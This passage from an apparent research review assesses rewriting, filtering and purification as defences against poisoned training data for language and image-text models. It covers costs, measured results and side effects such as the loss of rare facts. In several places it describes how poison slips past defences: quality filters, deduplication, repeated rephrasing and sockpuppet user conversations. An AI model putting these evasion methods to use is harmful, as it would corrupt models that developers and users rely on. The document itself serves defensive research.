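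*Deep Ignorance* also contains a small test of rewriting. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to contain false information, subtly in one version and blatantly in another. They then mixed the rewritten documents into the data for the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess some answers, and that falsifying documents one at a time didn't produce a coherent false belief.

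The aim was to mislead the model, so the result is little evidence about a rewriter that tries to restore honest text. But it is a warning about replacing harmful documents instead of dropping them. The model still learns about a subject from a rewritten document, so a developer who wants to prevent that does better to drop the document.

### Images and captions

Image-text models can also be poisoned, through either the images or the captions. The survey by Li and colleagues describes attacks that make a model treat images containing a trigger as if they showed something else, and others that make it describe one concept when it sees another. PureGen, DataElixir and ECLIPSE evaluated their purified images by training classifiers with a fixed list of classes, which leaves open how purification affects a model that learns from free-form captions.

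Writing new captions may not help if the pictures are poisoned too. Li and colleagues list faint perturbations that make image-text models produce text of the attacker's choice. The captioning model could therefore give a perturbed picture the caption the attacker wants. Purifying the picture before captioning it might prevent this but also remove the small details that a good caption needs.

The Poisoned Data Detector, a 2026 system, applies the filtering approach to images. It is meant for datasets that a self-supervised model, which learns without human labels, has assembled for training a foundation model. A published model called ImageBind turns each image into a list of numbers, which an ordinary classifier uses to separate attacked images from clean ones. The developers tested several classifiers on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary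 between two groups of points, did best, including on two sets of face pictures unlike those it was trained on.

The design handles new attacks by adding new detectors, so somebody has to recognise an attack before the system can catch it. False alarms are also a problem at this scale. The attack that Carlini and colleagues tested on LAION-400M needed only 1,000 replaced images. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images would discard about 4 million images from that dataset to catch those 1,000.

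## Rewriting and filtering in real training pipelines, and what they cost

Developers already use language models to rewrite trillions of tokens of pretraining text, but they do it to make the text better training material. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares one common form, restating web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English, to aggressive quality filtering.

One of the largest published examples is the pretraining data for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how another company, DatologyAI, prepared the data for this and the smaller Trinity models. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. It selected high-quality pages, then changed their format, tone or structure,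 for example by turning an article into questions and answers. The method builds on *BeyondWeb* (2025), which had already helped to produce the data for an earlier Arcee model.

The other example is FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). The team, mainly at Hugging Face, had a small model, SmolLM2, rewrite web pages as maths problems, FAQs, tables and tutorials. They chose these formats by training models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and comparing their average scores on 12 benchmarks.

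Both teams wanted better training data. In describing that data, neither team lists protection against poisoning as a goal or reports a test with planted poison. Higher benchmark scores are not evidence of protection, because ordinary benchmarks contain no triggers.

### Pipelines that keep the original pages

These pipelines would make poor purifiers as they stand, mainly because developers usually keep the original web text in the corpus, where a poisoned page can still affect the model even if its rewritten copy is clean. Niklaus and colleagues got better results from an equal mixture of rewritten and original text than from rewritten text alone, though the difference was small for maths problems (15.3 against 15.2 on their scale) and larger for tutorials (14.3 against 12.3). *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also trains on rephrased pages together with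 the originals.

Rewriting a page several times could also increase the number of poisoned documents. FinePhrase restates pages in four formats, so a false claim that survives could appear four times in different words. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. If the four versions affect a model as much as four separate documents would, an attacker would need to plant only a quarter as many, though nobody has tested this.

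Rewriting also makes pages that a quality filter would have dropped worth using. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality corpus with rewritten low-quality pages, and the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. This helps when good text is scarce, but it admits pages that an attacker may find easier to create.

To purify its data, a developer would have to replace the originals, and the same experiments suggest that model quality would remain acceptable. Models trained only on rewritten text scored between 12.3 and 15.2, compared with 11.8 for a model trained on the original high-quality pages. A developer could reasonably compromise by keeping originals from publishers it trusts and replacing everything else, but this approach would need its own test with planted poison.

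The filters that developers apply before rewriting don't reliably remove poisoned documents. In FinePhrase's experiments, a classifier scored pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, which has little to do with whether an attacker planted a comment below the main text. Graf and colleagues' poisoned comments passed standard quality filters nearly as often as natural ones. Removing duplicates would stop an attacker who posts one document thousands of times, but it would probably miss the documents Souly and colleagues used, since each combined a passage of ordinary text with its own random tokens.

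### Generative Data Refinement

Google DeepMind has published a method much closer to purification. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, rewrite items to remove private or toxic content and keep everything else. They define the task with a test h, which equals 1 when an item is acceptable, and a distance Δ between two items. For each original x, the rewriter should produce a y with

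h(y) = 1 and Δ(x, y) as small as possible

In practice, the rewriter is a language model with an instruction describing what to remove.

They tested the method on more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of personal data, such as driving-licence numbers. They compared it with a commercial service that uses a separate detector for each kind.

| Method | Private items caught (recall) | Changes that were justified (precision) |
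|---|---|---|
| Commercial detectors | 53% | 52% |
| Rewriting with Gemini Pro 1.5 | 99% | 80% |

To measure precision, they put the same numbers into sentences where they were harmless, such as scientific measurements. Precision was 80%, and there were about as many harmless numbers as private ones, which implies that the rewriter also changed roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. These cases were deliberately confusing, but a scientific corpus contains many long numbers that matter.

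Another experiment tested what a model could still learn, using 10,000 invented companies, each with a current chief executive whose name was public and an incoming one whose name was secret. A model trained on the raw records answered 32% of the questions about public facts and 26% of those about secrets. A model trained on the rewritten records answered 25% and 0%. The commercial service also protected every secret, but it removed so many names that the model couldn't answer any of the public questions either.

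For toxic content, they rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from an abusive section of the forum 4chan. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below that of conversations the rewriting model generated from scratch. A model trained on the cleaned messages answered 92% of questions about facts in the originals. That figure may overstate how much information survived, because the rewriting model also chose which facts to test, and a fact it overlooked would be missing from both the rewritten messages and the test.

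Jiang and colleagues don't present the method as a defence against poisoning, and their experiments contain no planted attacks. A developer who used it that way could not check whether it had removed an unknown trigger or a hidden preference, as they can with a passport number or an insult.

### Data from a company's own users

The method's main purpose is to make data outside the public web usable, including text that users write and companies store. The experiments used invented records, open-source code and public forum posts as stand-ins for such data.

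A developer that trains on its own user logs knows which account wrote each message, but not why the user wrote it. Someone could hold hundreds of polite conversations that all favour one product, hoping that the developer trains on them. A model instructed to remove private or toxic content would leave these conversations almost unchanged, because they contain neither.

Knowing the source of training text still helps, because a developer can limit how much comes from one account or drop everything from an account caught misbehaving. These measures work against a single user but not against someone who controls thousands of accounts.

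A rewriter that processes one item at a time also cannot detect a pattern spread across many items. Jiang and colleagues describe the same problem with privacy, where a reader may infer a secret from several documents that each look harmless. They leave it for future work.

### The time needed to purify a billion images

The table scales up the times that Bhat and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 from 50,000 images to a billion. On a TPU v3, a type of Google processor, the 50,000 images took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with diffusion. The table's figures are based on the assumption that time is proportional to the number of pixels, so a 256 × 256 image takes 64 times as long as a 32 × 32 image.

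| Purifier | A billion 32 × 32 images | A billion 256 × 256 images | The larger images on 1,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 214 days | 37 years | 14 days |
| Diffusion | 968 days | 170 years | 62 days |
| Codebook, if 50 times faster than diffusion | 19 days | 3.4 years | 1.2 days |

A large developer could handle the workload in the last column, since each image can be processed separately on any free processor. The estimates exclude training the purifier, moving the images and any extra steps that larger images might need. Newer hardware or a diffusion model that works on compressed images would shorten the times. Bhat and colleagues counted no added time for JPEG compression, which did nearly as well on the easier benchmarks.

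The bottom row is the least certain. Branch and colleagues claim that their codebook purifier is more than 50 times faster than purifiers that work in many steps, but they base this on the number of passes through the network and publish no running times. The number of passes is a poor guide to running time. Bhat and colleagues' energy-based purifier takes 150 steps and their diffusion purifier takes 75, yet the energy-based one finishes in less than a quarter of the time. The main codebook model has 300 million parameters, so one pass through it may take a lot of computation.

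Branch and colleagues also purify each batch of images during classifier training, so a 100-epoch run purifies each image 100 times. This repetition could cancel the whole advantage. A developer can avoid it by purifying the dataset once and storing the results.

*Ambient Dataloops* (2026) refines image data on a larger scale, again to improve quality rather than to defend against poisoning. It uses a generative model to improve that model's own training set, and its experiments include image generators trained on tens of millions of samples.

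### The cost of rewriting a corpus

A simple estimate for text starts from the number of operations per token. A language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read a token and another 2N to write one. Training on a token takes about 6N, because the model also has to work out how to adjust its weights. If the rewritten text is as long as the original, rewriting therefore adds the following share to the cost of training:

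4 × (rewriter's parameters) / (6 × trained model's parameters)

| Rewriter | Training a 70-billion model | Training Trinity Large (13 billion active) | Training an 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 1.6% | 9% | 14% |
| 8 billion parameters | 8% | 41% | 67% |
| 70 billion parameters | 67% | 359% | 583% |

The middle column shows why total size can mislead. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token, so training it takes little compute for its size, and the compute for rewriting looks correspondingly large. Jiang and colleagues give a lower worst case, about a third of a training run, which matches two operations for rewriting against six for training. They seem to count either reading or writing, but not both.

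The formula omits failed outputs, repeated attempts, and the instruction that the rewriter must read with every item. More importantly, it doesn't account for differences in speed between operations. A model generates tokens one at a time, which usually leaves much of a processor idle, whereas training processes long stretches of text at once.

Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 hours on H100 processors to produce FinePhrase. Each processor can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so if SmolLM2 read as many tokens as it wrote, the rewriting used about 6% of the processors' capacity. The same calculation gives about 9% for REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens that took about 352,000 hours with a 70-billion-parameter rewriter. If a training run uses 40% of capacity, rewriting takes four to seven times as much processor time, relative to training, as the table suggests.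 For an 8-billion-parameter rewriter and a 70-billion-parameter model, that raises rewriting from 8% of the training time to between a third and a half.

Even so, a serious developer could afford to run a small rewriter. Rewriting 17 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Trinity Large, would take 2,048 H100s about ten days at FinePhrase's rate of 33 million tokens per processor-hour. Arcee trained the model on the same number of newer processors.

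It isn't clear, however, whether a small rewriter can purify training data. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from rewriters above about a billion parameters, but they measured benchmark scores, not how well the rewriters removed harmful content. In DeepMind's privacy tests, smaller models caught nearly as many private items as Gemini Pro 1.5 but made many more unnecessary changes. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples closed that gap. To do the same for poison, a developer would first need examples of the attack, and would have none if the attack were unknown.

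### Measured times in fine-tuning

Halloran and Bhatt timed their defences, using an 8-billion-parameter rewriter to protect a model of the same size. They report average times over ten runs, in minutes on a single graphics processor.

| Defence | Rewriting | Training | Answering test prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.38 | 0.30 | 4.68 |
| Same instruction, no examples | 0.57 | 4.48 | 0.29 | 5.34 |
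| Plain paraphrasing | 0.43 | 5.70 | 0.30 | 6.43 |
| Rewriting with benign examples | 1.13 | 5.05 | 0.30 | 6.48 |
| CROW | none | 8.85 | 0.30 | 9.15 |
| CleanGen | none | 4.38 | 29.28 | 33.67 |

Rewriting with benign examples made the whole process take 38% longer. Over a third of the extra time came from slower training, presumably because the rewritten items were longer. Of the rewriting methods, plain paraphrasing rewrote the data fastest but led to the slowest training, so its total time was almost the same.

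CleanGen made answering almost 100 times slower. That slowdown would recur every time somebody used the model, whereas a company only has to rewrite its training data once.

The 38% figure would not carry over to pretraining. Halloran and Bhatt trained for five epochs, so they used each rewritten item five times. A pretraining run typically uses most of its text once or a few times, so the compute used for rewriting would be spread over fewer passes. Fine-tuning sets are also small enough that this compute hardly matters. At the measured speed, rewriting 52,000 items, about the number in each of the sets in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, would take a little over an hour.

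### Rare facts, styles and languages

Rewriting tends to make text shorter. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, the original documents averaged 1,243 tokens and the rephrased ones 708, partly because the output was limited to 1,024 tokens. Some of the missing text was surely padding, but a model asked for an encyclopedia-style article will also leave out details that seem minor.

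Such omissions affect rare facts most. Suppose a rewriter keeps a given detail 80% of the time, independently on each page. A fact on one page then has a 20% chance of disappearing from the corpus, while a fact on five pages has about a 0.03% chance. Models also retain rare facts less reliably and need disproportionately more data to learn them, according to evidence described in the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

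A rewriter that drops details more or less at random helps the attacker, who can repeat the poison in hundreds of planted documents. A local historian may have described an event only once, so the rewriter will lose that account long before it removes the poison.

Rewriting can also make text monotonous. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models to turn pages into maths problems and examined 10,000 outputs from each. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its outputs with "Problem:", while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. In a separate sample of 1,000, Qwen 3 followed the required format every time, but only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution. SmolLM2's text was still better training data, which the team attributes to its variety. This is a problem for purification, which needs a rewriter that is both varied and faithful to its source.

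The losses appeared on tests of everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how an ordinary situation is likely to continue, a model trained partly on rewritten tables scored 7.7, compared with 9.3 for one trained on a good corpus of web pages. The tables produced a larger gain on reading comprehension, so the loss was not visible in the average score. Adding original web text restored much of the missing ability, which is one reason developers keep it in the mixture.

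Niklaus and colleagues evaluated only English. Trinity Large's data include about a trillion tokens of synthetic multilingual text, and its developers name 14 target languages besides English, all with many millions of speakers. A model that performs poorly in a smaller language may replace correct but unusual phrasing with wording closer to a translation from English. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that training on model output erodes rare linguistic forms, and cites experiments in which unlikely events disappeared first over repeated rounds of training. Rewriting a real page once should do less damage than these repeated rounds, but each new generation of models may be trained partly on text that the previous one rewrote.

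Light editing avoids most of these losses. Jiang and colleagues compared 10,000 of their cleaned forum messages with one another and found almost no more repeated phrasing than among the originals. The overlap between pairs was 0.0038 after cleaning and 0.0037 before, compared with 0.012 for invented conversations. But their rewriter preserved this variety by changing only what appeared to need cleaning, so it would also leave in place a poison that looks like ordinary text.
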